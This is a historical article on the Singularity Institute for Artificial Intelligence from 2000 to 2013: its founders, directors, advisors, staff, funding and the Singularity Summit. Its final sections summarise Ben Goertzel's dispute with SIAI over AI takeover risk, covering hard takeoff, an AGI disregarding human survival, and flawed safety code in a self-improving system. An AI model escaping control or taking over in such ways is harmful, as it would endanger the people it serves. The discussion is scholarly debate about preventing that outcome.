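# The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence: its directors, staff and advisors, 2000–2013

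## The founders, the board and the advisors

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) was a small American nonprofit that worked on designing machines more intelligent than people. It was founded in Georgia in July 2000, moved to California in 2005, and in January 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the name it still has. The "Singularity" in its original name is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future hard to foresee. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders, was SIAI's main researcher from the start.

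SIAI first aimed to build a smarter-than-human AI. It planned to start with a "seed AI", a program that could understand and rewrite its own code to make itself more intelligent. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) had already proposed an institution to pursue this goal. In a September 2000 mailing-list exchange that included a reply from Brian Atkins, another founder, Yudkowsky wrote: "We're here to build the superintelligence." According to MIRI's own history, the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI, but between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky realised that such a machine might not share human values, and SIAI moved most of its research to that problem. He called the solution Friendly AI, a superhuman AI designed so that its goals benefit people.

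The turn was more gradual than this suggests. SIAI already stated in its tax return for 2000 that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology built largely on SIAI's archived pages. A return for 2000 would normally date from 2001, so the wording may not go back to the founding. Yudkowsky's notice *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, written for the Foresight Institute, a California nanotechnology organisation, named both seed AI and Friendly AI as subjects of SIAI's work. His book-length *Creating Friendly AI* came out in June 2001.

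By 2004, SIAI had changed the order of its work. Emerson (2004), in *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, still described a project to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the range of thinking that people do. But SIAI now had a policy of not starting any project that might endanger humanity's existence until it had proof that the net result would be good for everyone. It thought its design for a seed AI was nearly complete but the theory of Friendliness was far from complete, so it had to delay building the AI.

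### Who holds which kind of post

A nonprofit's board of directors has legal authority over it and appoints its chief officer. The officers, such as an executive director, a secretary and a treasurer, run it on the board's behalf, and the staff work under them. One person can be a director, an officer and a staff member. For example, a paid researcher may also be the secretary and have a vote on the board. Members of an advisory board have no such authority. They give advice and let the nonprofit use their names, which is often more useful to it than the advice.

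The best evidence for who held which post is Form 990, the annual return that most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file. It lists officers, directors and their pay, along with income and spending. Smaller organisations may file a shorter version, Form 990-EZ. SIAI did so for 2002 to 2004 and again for 2008, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart, 2011), an outsider's reading of the returns.

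### The founding

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky incorporated SIAI on 27 July 2000, according to the institute's own "About" page, which Timelines quotes. Wikipedia's article on SIAI as it stood in November 2005 gave the date as 22 July and listed only Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins as founders. The institute's page is the better authority on both points because the organisation was describing its own legal form. MIRI also names the same three people today. The founders may have signed the papers on the 22nd and the state accepted them on the 27th, but that is a guess.

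All three came from the Extropians mailing list, whose members discussed how technology might transform human life. Within weeks of the incorporation, they had taken on separate roles. Brian Atkins signed his messages as "Director". Sabine Atkins, a foreign-language correspondent moving into web development and system administration, told the list in *Introducing another Atkins* that she was one of SIAI's directors. Yudkowsky signed as "Research Fellow", which is a staff title. Going by how the three described themselves, the people who governed SIAI at the start were the Atkinses.

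There is little to report about Brian Atkins's business career. The 2005 article calls him an internet entrepreneur, and Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011) describes both Atkinses that way. Neither version names a company, and the later one has a banner asking for more citations.

Some accounts treat the couple as funders of an institute that Yudkowsky founded. The incorporation statement and the couple's own use of the title of director in September 2000 support calling them founders. The evidence that they were funders is more circumstantial. SIAI opened for donations only in April 2001, so somebody close to it must have met any costs in the first eight months, and an internet entrepreneur on the board is the obvious candidate. No ledger or filing so far confirms this, and Reinhart had no financial data for 2000 or 2001. The couple could have been both, since people who incorporate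 a nonprofit and sit on its first board are its founders whether or not they also fund it.

### A very small institute, 2001–2003

On 8 April 2001, *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced that SIAI had become a public charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which let American donors deduct their gifts. Most of what SIAI produced over the next two years was Yudkowsky's writing. *General Intelligence and Seed AI* appeared in May 2001, *Creating Friendly AI* in June, and a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, the fullest statement of his theory of AI, in April 2002.

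SIAI's one engineering project was Flare, an open-source programming language that it launched on 23 July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin. Flare was meant to combine features of Python, Java, Lisp and several other languages in a form suited to a program that must inspect and change itself. Accounts differ on when the project ended. Timelines, relying on a wiki attached to Yudkowsky's SL4 mailing list, puts the official cancellation in 2003. The 2005 Wikipedia article says SIAI "quietly shelved" the work less than a year after the launch, which would mean by the summer of 2002. They could both be right if the work stopped by then and SIAI announced the cancellation in 2003. The 2005 article gives as the reason that SIAI's people had concluded that inventing a new language for AI showed an ignorance of the theoretical foundations of the problem. The 2011 version says instead that Friendly AI had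 come to take up more of the institute's attention.

SIAI funded Yudkowsky's own work through research grants. Reinhart found these grants in the returns for 2002 to 2005, and salaries for the key officers only from 2006. He adds that, according to the returns, no "public funds" went into the grants because Yudkowsky was also an officer. The phrase is unclear but may mean government money. If it meant donations from the public, it would be hard to reconcile with the bulletin of May 2004, in which SIAI asked for such donations, up to $10,000 with matching gifts, to pay Yudkowsky what it called a "subsistence salary".

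Volunteers did much of the remaining work. On 6 September 2002 SIAI appointed Christian Rovner as volunteer coordinator, and a month later it set up a mailing list for volunteers. The 2005 article describes Rovner's position as full-time, but it was probably unpaid, because the same article describes Tyler Emerson, who arrived in 2004, as the second full-time employee, and that year's bulletin includes Rovner in its thanks to volunteers.

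In an update to the SL4 list on 30 April 2003, which Timelines summarises, Yudkowsky wrote that SIAI needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers with a book on the theory and practice of rationality. SIAI had no executive director until Emerson took the job in March 2004.

### The board of directors

The institute's tax returns should show who sat on the board each year, but ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, part of the news organisation's database of nonprofit filings, lists officers only from the 2014 return onward. The returns for 2001 to 2009 are available there only as downloadable documents, and the entries for 2010 to 2013 give financial totals without names. Other records show who was on the board at two points before 2013, and the 2014 return shows who was on it soon after.

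| Date | Directors named | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins | their own messages |
| January 2008 | Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins, Tyler Emerson, Ray Kurzweil, Michael Raimondi | *Master Document* |
| 2014 | Edwin Evans (chairman), Matthew Fallshaw, Kevin Fischer (treasurer), Michael Vassar, Eliezer Yudkowsky (secretary) | ProPublica |

The 2008 list comes from *Master Document* (2008), an internal planning draft dated 9 January. Whoever later posted it warned that it was very old and belonged to a practically "non-existent version of SIAI". That is a reason to distrust its plans, many of which are blank headings, but a list of sitting directors is harder to get wrong, although Kurzweil's case shows that it could happen.

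Nobody on the 2008 list appears on the 2014 list. Emerson left SIAI early in 2009 and presumably left the board at the same time. It is unknown when the Atkinses, the only directors known to have served since the founding, gave up their seats. Evans had been a supporter for a decade by 2014; his $7,000 gift is the largest in the May 2004 bulletin. Vassar became SIAI's president in 2009 and kept a seat on the board after leaving the staff.

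Yudkowsky, SIAI's best-known founder, may not always have been on its board. The returns for 2002 to 2005 list him as an officer, but an officer need not be a director. The 2008 draft lists him only under "Team", as research fellow. By 2014 he was both director and secretary. If the draft is right, he was not on the board at the start of 2008 and joined or rejoined it within the next six years.

There are few records of what the board did. In 2011, when the institute was eleven years old, the board ratified SIAI's first strategic plan and made Luke Muehlhauser executive director. Muehlhauser recalled the ratification in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, and said he had spent over a hundred hours on the plan as an intern.

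### The advisory board

According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, SIAI announced an advisory board on 14 October 2004 with two members: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and Christine Peterson, vice president of policy at the Foresight Nanotech Institute. Kurzweil, an inventor and author of books on the future of technology, and Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing, joined before the end of the year. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, joined on 13 February 2006, while he was matching donations to SIAI. The 2008 draft lists eight advisors, including four from the technical side of AI and computing who had joined since 2004. The cosmologist Max Tegmark joined last. Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, shared the news on 14 March 2010 with a link to SIAI's post of 3 March.

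| Advisor | Affiliation | Joined | Last dated mention as advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | October 2004 | April 2011 |
| Christine Peterson | Foresight Nanotech Institute | October 2004 | April 2011 |
| Aubrey de Grey | Methuselah Foundation | late 2004 | April 2011 |
| Ray Kurzweil | inventor and author | late 2004 | October 2010 |
| Peter Thiel | Clarium Capital Management | February 2006 | April 2011 |
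| Peter Cheeseman | NASA Ames Research Center | by January 2008 | January 2008 |
| Neil Jacobstein | Teknowledge | by January 2008 | January 2008 |
| Stephen Omohundro | Self-Aware Systems | by January 2008 | January 2008 |
| Barney Pell | Powerset | by January 2008 | January 2008 |
| Max Tegmark | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | March 2010 | March 2010 |

The last column gives the date when each name was last recorded, which is not evidence that the person left. The 2011 Wikipedia article names Bostrom, de Grey, Thiel and Peterson only as examples. A dated list is still missing for 2012 and for the month of the renaming. The most likely place to find one is in archived copies of SIAI's website, singinst.org, since the institute had a page for its board and staff as early as 2004.

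It is hard to tell how much advice the advisors gave. *February 2008 Update*, an email to supporters (Emerson, 2008), has a "Leadership news" section that covers Kurzweil, Thiel, Omohundro and de Grey along with members of staff. The items are about the advisors' own activities: an interview with Thiel in *Reason* magazine, another with Omohundro about AI and nanotechnology, and a conference on ageing that de Grey was hosting. SIAI evidently thought its connection with them was worth advertising. But readers could not have told from the email who was an advisor and who was a director, which may be part of the reason later accounts disagree about Kurzweil.

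Kurzweil became an advisor in late 2004. By January 2008 he had moved, on paper, to the board of directors, since the planning draft lists him there and not among the advisors. In October 2010 Ben Goertzel, SIAI's former director of research and himself an advisor, again counted him among the advisors. Wikipedia still listed him as a director in April 2011, but its footnote cites only an essay by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, "I, Rodney Brooks, Am a Robot", and no SIAI source, so the entry was quite possibly out of date. Kurzweil was most likely an advisor, then a director for a time around 2008, then an advisor again by late 2010, though no document gives the exact date of either change.

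Even Kurzweil's directorship may have been nominal. A later review of the board's minutes suggested that he and Emerson had misunderstood each other, and that for most of his time on the board Kurzweil did not know he was a director.

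## Tyler Emerson and the Singularity Summit, 2004–2009

Tyler Emerson was SIAI's first executive director. SIAI announced his appointment on 4 March 2004, according to its May 2004 bulletin. The 2005 Wikipedia article gives his hiring date as 11 March. The bulletin is the better source because Emerson sent it out himself about ten weeks after the announcement, but he may have started work a week after the announcement.

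According to the bulletin, Emerson was responsible for "guiding the Institute", and his fields were nonprofit management, marketing, fundraising, leadership and planning. Yudkowsky remained responsible for research, and Emerson's job was to build a larger and more cohesive community with the resources to develop Friendly AI.

Little is on record about Emerson's earlier career, and Timelines still lists "who is Tyler Emerson?" among the things to find out. He had worked with the futurist John Smart to organise the first Accelerating Change Conference, a yearly meeting at Stanford University about the pace of technological change, so he had some experience of running a futurist conference there before SIAI helped to start another in 2006.

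### Outreach staff and the Canadian branch

SIAI announced Michael Anissimov as advocacy director on 7 April 2004. He had volunteered for two years and had spoken at a transhumanist conference at Yale in 2003. SIAI said he would represent it at conferences, do outreach and write about its mission for a wider audience. The post was part-time until August 2005, when SIAI hired him full-time.

According to Timelines, SIAI hired Anissimov as media director in early 2009. It is unclear whether he had left in the meantime or only changed his title. He was still media director in December 2012 and left in January 2013.

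The new team's first campaign was a website about Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules meant to keep robots from harming people. SIAI launched it on 14 July 2004, two days before the film *I, Robot* came out, to argue that such rules would not make an AI moral. The popular technology site Slashdot linked to it. SIAI also raised $35,000 for its research fellowship in a fundraiser from July to October.

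Two other people joined in 2004, according to the 2005 article. Michael Wilson, a British software engineer, became an associate researcher on 1 June, which made him SIAI's second official researcher, after Yudkowsky. Michael Roy Ames, one of the volunteers thanked in the May bulletin, set up a Canadian branch, SIAI-CA, so that Canadian donors could get tax relief. The Canadian tax authority recognised it as a charity.

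### The move to California and Thiel's money

SIAI moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area on 2 February 2005. Emerson settled in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in Santa Clara, and Anissimov moved to Santa Clara that August. According to the 2005 article, SIAI moved because dozens of its donors and supporters already lived nearby.

Within a year SIAI had a much richer supporter, Peter Thiel, who would soon become an advisor. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006, he matched donations up to $100,000. Other donors gave enough to reach the limit, so the fundraiser should have raised about $200,000. Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, was in San Francisco, so SIAI's move probably made it easier for its staff to meet him.

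*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, an April 2006 post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, credited Emerson with turning SIAI from a "force-of-will personal venture" into a professional advocacy group, with Thiel's support as the high point. Emerson wrote in to correct this, saying that Thiel had become involved partly because SIAI's vision and objectives, and especially Yudkowsky's work, impressed him. Both accounts can be true, since Yudkowsky had been publishing for years before SIAI had anyone whose job was to find donors.

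The gifts grew larger in 2007. Reinhart found three totaling $323,000: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. They made up most of the donations SIAI received that year. In 2008, SIAI spent more than it took in, apparently drawing on the surplus from 2007.

Thiel kept funding the institute after Emerson left. In February 2011 SIAI told GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, that it had brought in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Of this, $250,000, or between a third and a half, came from Thiel. According to Timelines, Thiel and later his foundation were important funders of the institute until 2015.

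Total officer pay in the tax returns jumped in 2006, when donations rose sharply and SIAI switched from research grants to salaries. Officer pay then fell steadily. Yudkowsky's base salary rose by 20 per cent in 2008, so the fall was presumably in the other officers' pay.

### What SIAI said it was for

While Emerson was director, SIAI described its purpose more cautiously and put more weight on building a research community. In the comments on the Fight Aging! post, a reader, Kip Werking, quoted SIAI's website as saying that the institute existed to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity, and asked why anyone who feared a disaster would want to hurry it. Emerson replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date. He wrote that SIAI wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was viable, and would build one only if the research showed that it was. He added that he was not confident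 the outcome would be good.

In 2007, SIAI changed the statement of purpose in its tax returns from creating a Friendly AI to developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI, supporting new research and fostering a research community. That year it also started a blog and a series of interviews, released an introductory video and made Ben Goertzel its director of research. It added a summer intern programme in 2008.

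Emerson left in early 2009. Timelines takes the date from SIAI's list of recent accomplishments and gives no reason for his departure. No public explanation from SIAI or Emerson is known. Michael Vassar introduced himself as president on 16 February 2009, so Emerson had probably left by then.

### The Singularity Summit

The Singularity Summit was the most visible project SIAI started under Emerson. The first was a free one-day event at Stanford on 13 May 2006. The university's Symbolic Systems Program was the host, according to the press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to the SL4 mailing list as *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*. SIAI was one of six co-sponsors, along with Thiel's Clarium Capital and Ray Kurzweil's website. Kurzweil gave the keynote, and Thiel and Emerson moderated. The writer Bill McKibben took part from Maine as a life-size 3D image.

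Later accounts disagree about who founded the Summit. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* page, which has recordings from all seven years, names MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel. The press release about the 2012 sale names SIAI at the top but only Kurzweil and Thiel further down. Before the first Summit took place, Fight Aging! called SIAI the main force behind it. Emerson replied that this was "partially accurate" but that it was a Stanford event, which the Symbolic Systems Program was organising. It is probably fairest to say that Stanford hosted the first Summit, SIAI did much of the work, and Kurzweil and Thiel brought money and famous names. The later Summits were SIAI's own events.

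| Year | Date and place | Organisers on record | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 13 May, Stanford | Symbolic Systems Program, with SIAI and other sponsors | Douglas Hofstadter, Nick Bostrom, Eric Drexler, Sebastian Thrun |
| 2007 | 8–9 September, San Francisco | SIAI under Emerson | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig, Stephen Omohundro |
| 2008 | 25 October, San Jose | SIAI under Emerson | Vernor Vinge, Esther Dyson, Cynthia Breazeal |
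| 2009 | 3–4 October, New York | SIAI under Vassar; Anissimov | David Chalmers, Stephen Wolfram, Marcus Hutter |
| 2010 | 14–15 August, San Francisco | Amy Willey, Anissimov | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, James Randi |
| 2011 | 15–16 October, New York | Willey, Anissimov | David Ferrucci, Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn |
| 2012 | 13–14 October, San Francisco | Willey, Anissimov | Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker, Temple Grandin |

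Kurzweil appeared at all seven summits. Willey, also SIAI's chief operating officer, was executive producer of the last three. *Michael Anissimov*, a short LessWrong wiki entry, lists Anissimov as a co-organiser from 2009 to 2012.

Attendance figures are only rough. In an online listing for the 2006 event, the user michaelroyames (2006), evidently the founder of the Canadian branch, wrote that there were seats for about 1,800 people, but this figure is for capacity rather than attendance. Forbes (2009) reported more than 800 people at that year's New York Summit. MIRI says the conference regularly drew over 800, while the notice for a talk by SIAI's visitors at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, gives the usual number as about 1,000. The notice was publicity material, so its figure may be too high.

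According to Reinhart, the Summit was free until 2008, when SIAI began charging for registration and accepting sponsors. But he also found that SIAI first received income from the event in 2007, so the second Summit may not have been free for everyone. That Summit cost $101,577 to run. Costs rose every year after that, and income from tickets and sponsors kept pace.

By 2009 a weekend ticket cost $498. If all 800 attendees had paid this, SIAI would have taken in almost $400,000. The Summit didn't make a surplus until 2010, so either many people paid less or holding it in New York was expensive. In February 2011 SIAI told GiveWell that the Summit was "(slightly) revenue-positive".

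Reinhart still thought the Summit was very valuable. He argued that a conference that covered its own costs gave SIAI publicity, contacts and future donors for free. He did not count the time that a very small staff spent on the conference.

Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, are often said to have used that year's Summit to reach Thiel, who became an early investor. The programme lists talks by Hassabis, on combining neuroscience with machine learning as a route to AGI, and by Legg, on measuring intelligence. Legg also sat on a panel with Yudkowsky and Goertzel. Thiel was one of SIAI's main donors, so its staff could easily have introduced them. The story is plausible, but Thiel is not among the listed speakers, and evidence that they met there would have to come from people who attended.

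### The sale to Singularity University

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit. Singularity University was a separate organisation in Silicon Valley that taught business and government leaders about fast-moving technologies, and Kurzweil was a co-founder and its chancellor. Singularity University also acquired the "Singularity Institute" brand and the domain singularity.org, so SIAI had to find a new name. SIAI was to remain a co-producer of the Summit in some later years.

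According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter*, Singularity University approached SIAI in late 2011 about buying the Summit, and the deal took a year to close. Luke Muehlhauser, by then SIAI's executive director, credited Vassar with making the conference worth buying and called the sale the nonprofit equivalent of "a successful exit". He also thanked Willey, but did not mention Emerson, who had run the first three Summits.

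Neither organisation gave a price when it announced the sale. Muehlhauser wrote only of a "sizable chunk of funding". The tax returns for 2012 and 2013, which MIRI links to from its *Transparency and Financials* page, may show the amount.

Muehlhauser's main reason for selling the Summit was that SIAI wanted to spend its money on research. In SIAI's *December 2012 Newsletter* he wrote that it had spent twelve years largely on building a movement, through the Summit, the website Less Wrong and other programmes. It now had enough supporters to find qualified researchers among them, if it could afford to hire them. SIAI put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, which could not be used for daily operations. A large single payment was probably more useful for funding that team than a conference with a small yearly surplus.

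He gave a second reason in the buyer's press release. The meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000, and people confused the two organisations.

Some supporters also thought the conference had never suited SIAI. In *The Singularity Wars* (2013), Joshua Fox, a research associate of the institute, called it "always off-topic". He complained that speakers talked about whatever technology interested them and that even SIAI's own people often strayed from the subject. A commenter found it bizarre that SIAI had given stage time to people who did not really agree with it.

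The programmes support Fox's account for the later years but not for the earlier ones. In 2007 Yudkowsky spoke on the challenge of Friendly AI and Omohundro on self-improving AI. In 2009 Hutter spoke on the theory of intelligent agents, and Anna Salamon, then on SIAI's staff, spoke on shaping an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence. By 2011 Yudkowsky's talk on open problems in Friendly AI shared the programme with talks on regenerative medicine, robot swarms and the economic crisis. SIAI's publicity had broadened as well. In 2006 SIAI described its main goal as ensuring the creation of beneficial AI. In a press release for the 2009 Summit, the Singularity Institute (2009) called itself a nonprofit that studied "the benefits and risks of advanced technologies".

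SIAI also lost two staff members, partly because of the sale. Willey had moved to Michigan at the end of 2012, and MIRI gave both the move and the sale as reasons for her departure. Anissimov left in January 2013 because of the sale and a change in communications strategy, though he continued to volunteer.

Muehlhauser wrote that the Summit was in good hands, but Singularity University did not continue it in its original form. According to Timelines, some of the Summit's character passed to EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference, which Willey helped organise in some years.

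## Michael Vassar, Ben Goertzel and the research fellows, 2009–2011

Michael Vassar introduced himself as SIAI's president on 16 February 2009 in a blog post, *Introducing Myself*, which is still on MIRI's website. He wrote that he had been taking over the management for a few weeks, and that donors and volunteers should now contact him instead of Tyler Emerson. He had a degree in biochemistry and an MBA, and had worked in several laboratories and served with the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan. He came to SIAI from SirGroovy.com, a music licensing firm he had founded. He had also written about the dangers of nanotechnology, including an analysis with Robert Freitas of the risks of advanced molecular manufacturing.

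Vassar said he had supported SIAI since its founding and had played a major role in arranging matching funds for its 2007 fundraiser. According to a biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, he raised a $200,000 challenge grant that summer. This was presumably the same money, and some of it may have come from that year's large donors.

Vassar planned to keep the Singularity Summit and to add research, both by SIAI's own staff and by outside scholars it would support with grants. He gave Shane Legg as an example of such a scholar. Legg's work on "Machine Super-Intelligence" had won a prize from SIAI's Canadian branch. Vassar also wanted to survey experts on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

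Rolf Nelson, Anna Salamon, Steve Rayhawk, Thomas McCabe and others had already designed software that took a person's probability estimates for future events and showed where the estimates contradicted one another. The software became a website, The Uncertain Future. According to Timelines, the site first appeared around October 2009, and SIAI released its code in February 2011.

### The Persistent Problems Group and Vassar's departure

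Vassar also wanted SIAI to work on problems other than AI. In February 2011 SIAI's staff described his main idea, the "Persistent Problems Group", to Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell. The group would be a panel of well-known experts assembled to make sense of the research on popular but poorly understood subjects, such as diet. Vassar hoped this would help the public and demonstrate that making sense of the world is a skill. Jasen Murray, who ran SIAI's fellows programme, understood the plan to be more ambitious. He commented on the interview notes that the group would also do experiments and employ promising young scientists full-time, so that they need not teach or apply for grants.

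The group still needed funding, and SIAI had not decided whether it would be part of the institute. The group probably never started. But Vassar's next venture, the company MetaMed, was similar in some ways. It sold personal medical research to patients disappointed by ordinary medicine, at prices starting around $5,000. According to HealthWorks Collective's *If Doctor's Opinion Isn't Enough, MetaMed Will Sell You Team Personal Medical*, Vassar got the idea while he was SIAI's president and working with outstanding scientists whom he thought society underused.

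The exact end of Vassar's presidency is uncertain, but January 2012 is the best-supported date. It comes from his biography on Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists and other thinkers. It is the most precise date available and agrees with Timelines, which gives only the year and says he left to found MetaMed. Some accounts end his presidency in 2011, probably because the board made Luke Muehlhauser executive director that November. President and executive director were different titles, so Vassar could have kept his for another two months. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute described him as "now with Panacea Research", which may have been an earlier name for MetaMed.

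### Goertzel and OpenCog

Under Emerson, SIAI had helped pay for an attempt to build AGI. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher with his own company, Novamente, led the project as SIAI's director of research. He and Yudkowsky had known each other since the late 1990s and had long disagreed. In his 2025 essay *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky visited his previous company, Webmind, in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. Yudkowsky also showed Goertzel his Flare language, which he planned to use to build an AGI himself.

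OpenCog, an open-source AGI system, began in 2008. SIAI gave it a grant, and Novamente donated software and designs developed since 2001. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, funded eleven interns for OpenCog that summer. They may have been some or all of SIAI's summer interns that year.

Goertzel (2010) wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* that he took the title of director of research while SIAI was helping to fund OpenCog, and that he never directed any other research there. Other people led the rest. They sometimes discussed working in a more unified way, but never did. He did not seem to mind, and called the arrangement ordinary for a small start-up.

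Timelines dates Goertzel's appointment to 2007, relying on MIRI's history page. Goertzel gives no date but connects the title with the funding of OpenCog, which he places in 2008. He may have been appointed while he and SIAI were still planning the project. In 2025 he placed his time at SIAI in the "early aughts", which is certainly too early.

According to Goertzel, SIAI's relationship with OpenCog "diminished substantially" when Vassar replaced Emerson. SIAI decided that the project no longer fit its focus, and after a delay Goertzel gave up the title of director of research, which no longer meant anything. He still had it when he spoke at the Summit in October 2009, and according to Timelines he stepped down in 2010. In *Ben Goertzel* (2010), a Less Wrong discussion thread that began after he had stepped down, a reader noticed that SIAI's page of advisors still listed him as director of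 research.

SIAI's tax returns show a similar change in 2010, when its stated purpose went from developing safe AGI to developing the "theory and particulars" of safe self-improving AI. SIAI also added the aim of making humanity more likely to survive future technology in other ways. The new wording suited SIAI, which no longer funded an AGI project and whose president was interested in other problems.

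### The "Scary Idea"

On 29 October 2010, Goertzel published an essay rejecting what he called SIAI's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design is highly likely to bring about the end of the human race. He wrote it after a post about his own AI project drew hostile comments from people influenced by SIAI, some of whom told him that building an AGI without a proof of its safety was equivalent to killing everyone. He remained an advisor to SIAI, praised the Summits and agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity.

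He said he had never found a clear argument for the idea, so he constructed one in his own words from four premises he had often heard from people around SIAI. He accepted that the argument made sense if the premises were true, but he doubted all of them to some degree.

| Premise Goertzel attributed to SIAI | His objection |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. | This is reasonably plausible, but great intelligence may bring a sense of connection with other beings. |
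| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly lose all respect for them. | Human values have always changed and already take many forms, so they are probably fairly robust. |
| Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself very rapidly (a "hard takeoff"), and people will have little hope of stopping it. | This is possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and progress to that level will be fairly gradual. |
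| A hard takeoff is highly likely to end in an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist, unless its design was provably Friendly. | Nobody knows how likely this is. It depends on features of the AGI that researchers will discover by experimenting with early systems. |

Most of these objections are that SIAI had not shown something to be likely. That is a fair answer to someone who claims disaster is highly probable, but it does not show that the risk is small. Goertzel admitted that he could not confidently estimate the odds of a hard takeoff.

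He also doubted that anyone could build a provably safe AGI. A proof about a real computer has to assume some theory of physics, and physicists revise their theories. The proof would also need a mathematically precise definition of safety or friendliness, and human values are too vague and changeable for that. He also expected any AGI that ran on a realistic amount of computing power to be partly unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to be practical.

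He proposed instead that researchers build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and video game characters, and study how they thought and how ethically they behaved. Humanity could then use a theory based on those results to decide whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies. He worried more about malicious people using early AGIs than about a hard takeoff. He also argued that delay would do harm, because people were dying of diseases that AGI could help to cure.

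This plan would work only if the early systems were safe to experiment on, which SIAI's supporters doubted. In February 2011, the staff told Karnofsky that publishing generally useful knowledge about building AGI could also be dangerous and work against their mission.

### Replies to Goertzel

In the *Ben Goertzel* thread, one reader replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the problem of fragile values. The reader was less worried about an AGI's human-like values drifting than about programmers failing to instill them because they underestimated how complex such values are. This argument is stronger than the premise in Goertzel's essay, and it holds even if human values are robust, as he claimed. Goertzel himself had written that nobody knew how to turn the everyday idea of safety into a precise goal.

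Another reader argued that ordinary software nearly always has bugs in the parts nobody has tested, so a self-improving AGI would probably have bugs in the part meant to stop it from killing people. An opponent replied that programs can already find and fix some of their own bugs, and that developers could increase an AGI's abilities in controlled steps. The reader asked how anyone would know that the AGI agreed with them about what counted as a bug.

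Some readers took Goertzel's side. One thought his gradual approach was reasonable and asked whether anyone had shown that Friendliness could be proved at all. Another said that an overly careful team would lose the race to a less careful one.

Goertzel was largely right that SIAI had no clear statement of its argument. Several readers said that they knew the argument, and one was shocked that Goertzel had missed it. But when others asked for a single document that set it out from start to finish, they mostly got lists of links. The closest was a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky, and a reader who looked through it could not find the argument.

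The economist Robin Hanson shared some of Goertzel's doubts, for different reasons, in his post *Goertzel on Friendly AI*. He was sceptical that one unnoticed machine could take over the world within a month. Even if it could, he thought a small, secretive team was unlikely to find a way to constrain it.

Muehlhauser and Goertzel debated their differences in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (January 2012). The dialogue began with a list of points on which Muehlhauser thought they agreed: AGI was likely this century, could destroy humanity, and would need careful effort to turn out well. Muehlhauser suspected that they really disagreed about how to reason. He wanted to rely on logic, probability theory, decision theory, and what psychologists know about human error. Goertzel replied that the mathematical case for always reasoning by probability assumes unlimited computing power. Muehlhauser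 answered that probability theory was an ideal that limited minds could approximate.

Goertzel and Muehlhauser came closest to addressing the essay's first premise when Goertzel said that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal. Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by human standards. He argued that a very intelligent machine could have any goal, so its intelligence would not make it friendly. Goertzel acknowledged that his own definition of intelligence also separated goals from ability, and he had only an intuition to offer in response.

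Goertzel's position has changed little since. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) argued that no method was likely to guarantee a friendly AGI, but that developers could still make one more likely. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of books by Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Goertzel wrote that both men often discussed the worst outcomes as if they had shown them to be likely, not just possible. This seems inconsistent with his 2010 essay, which had named Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea.

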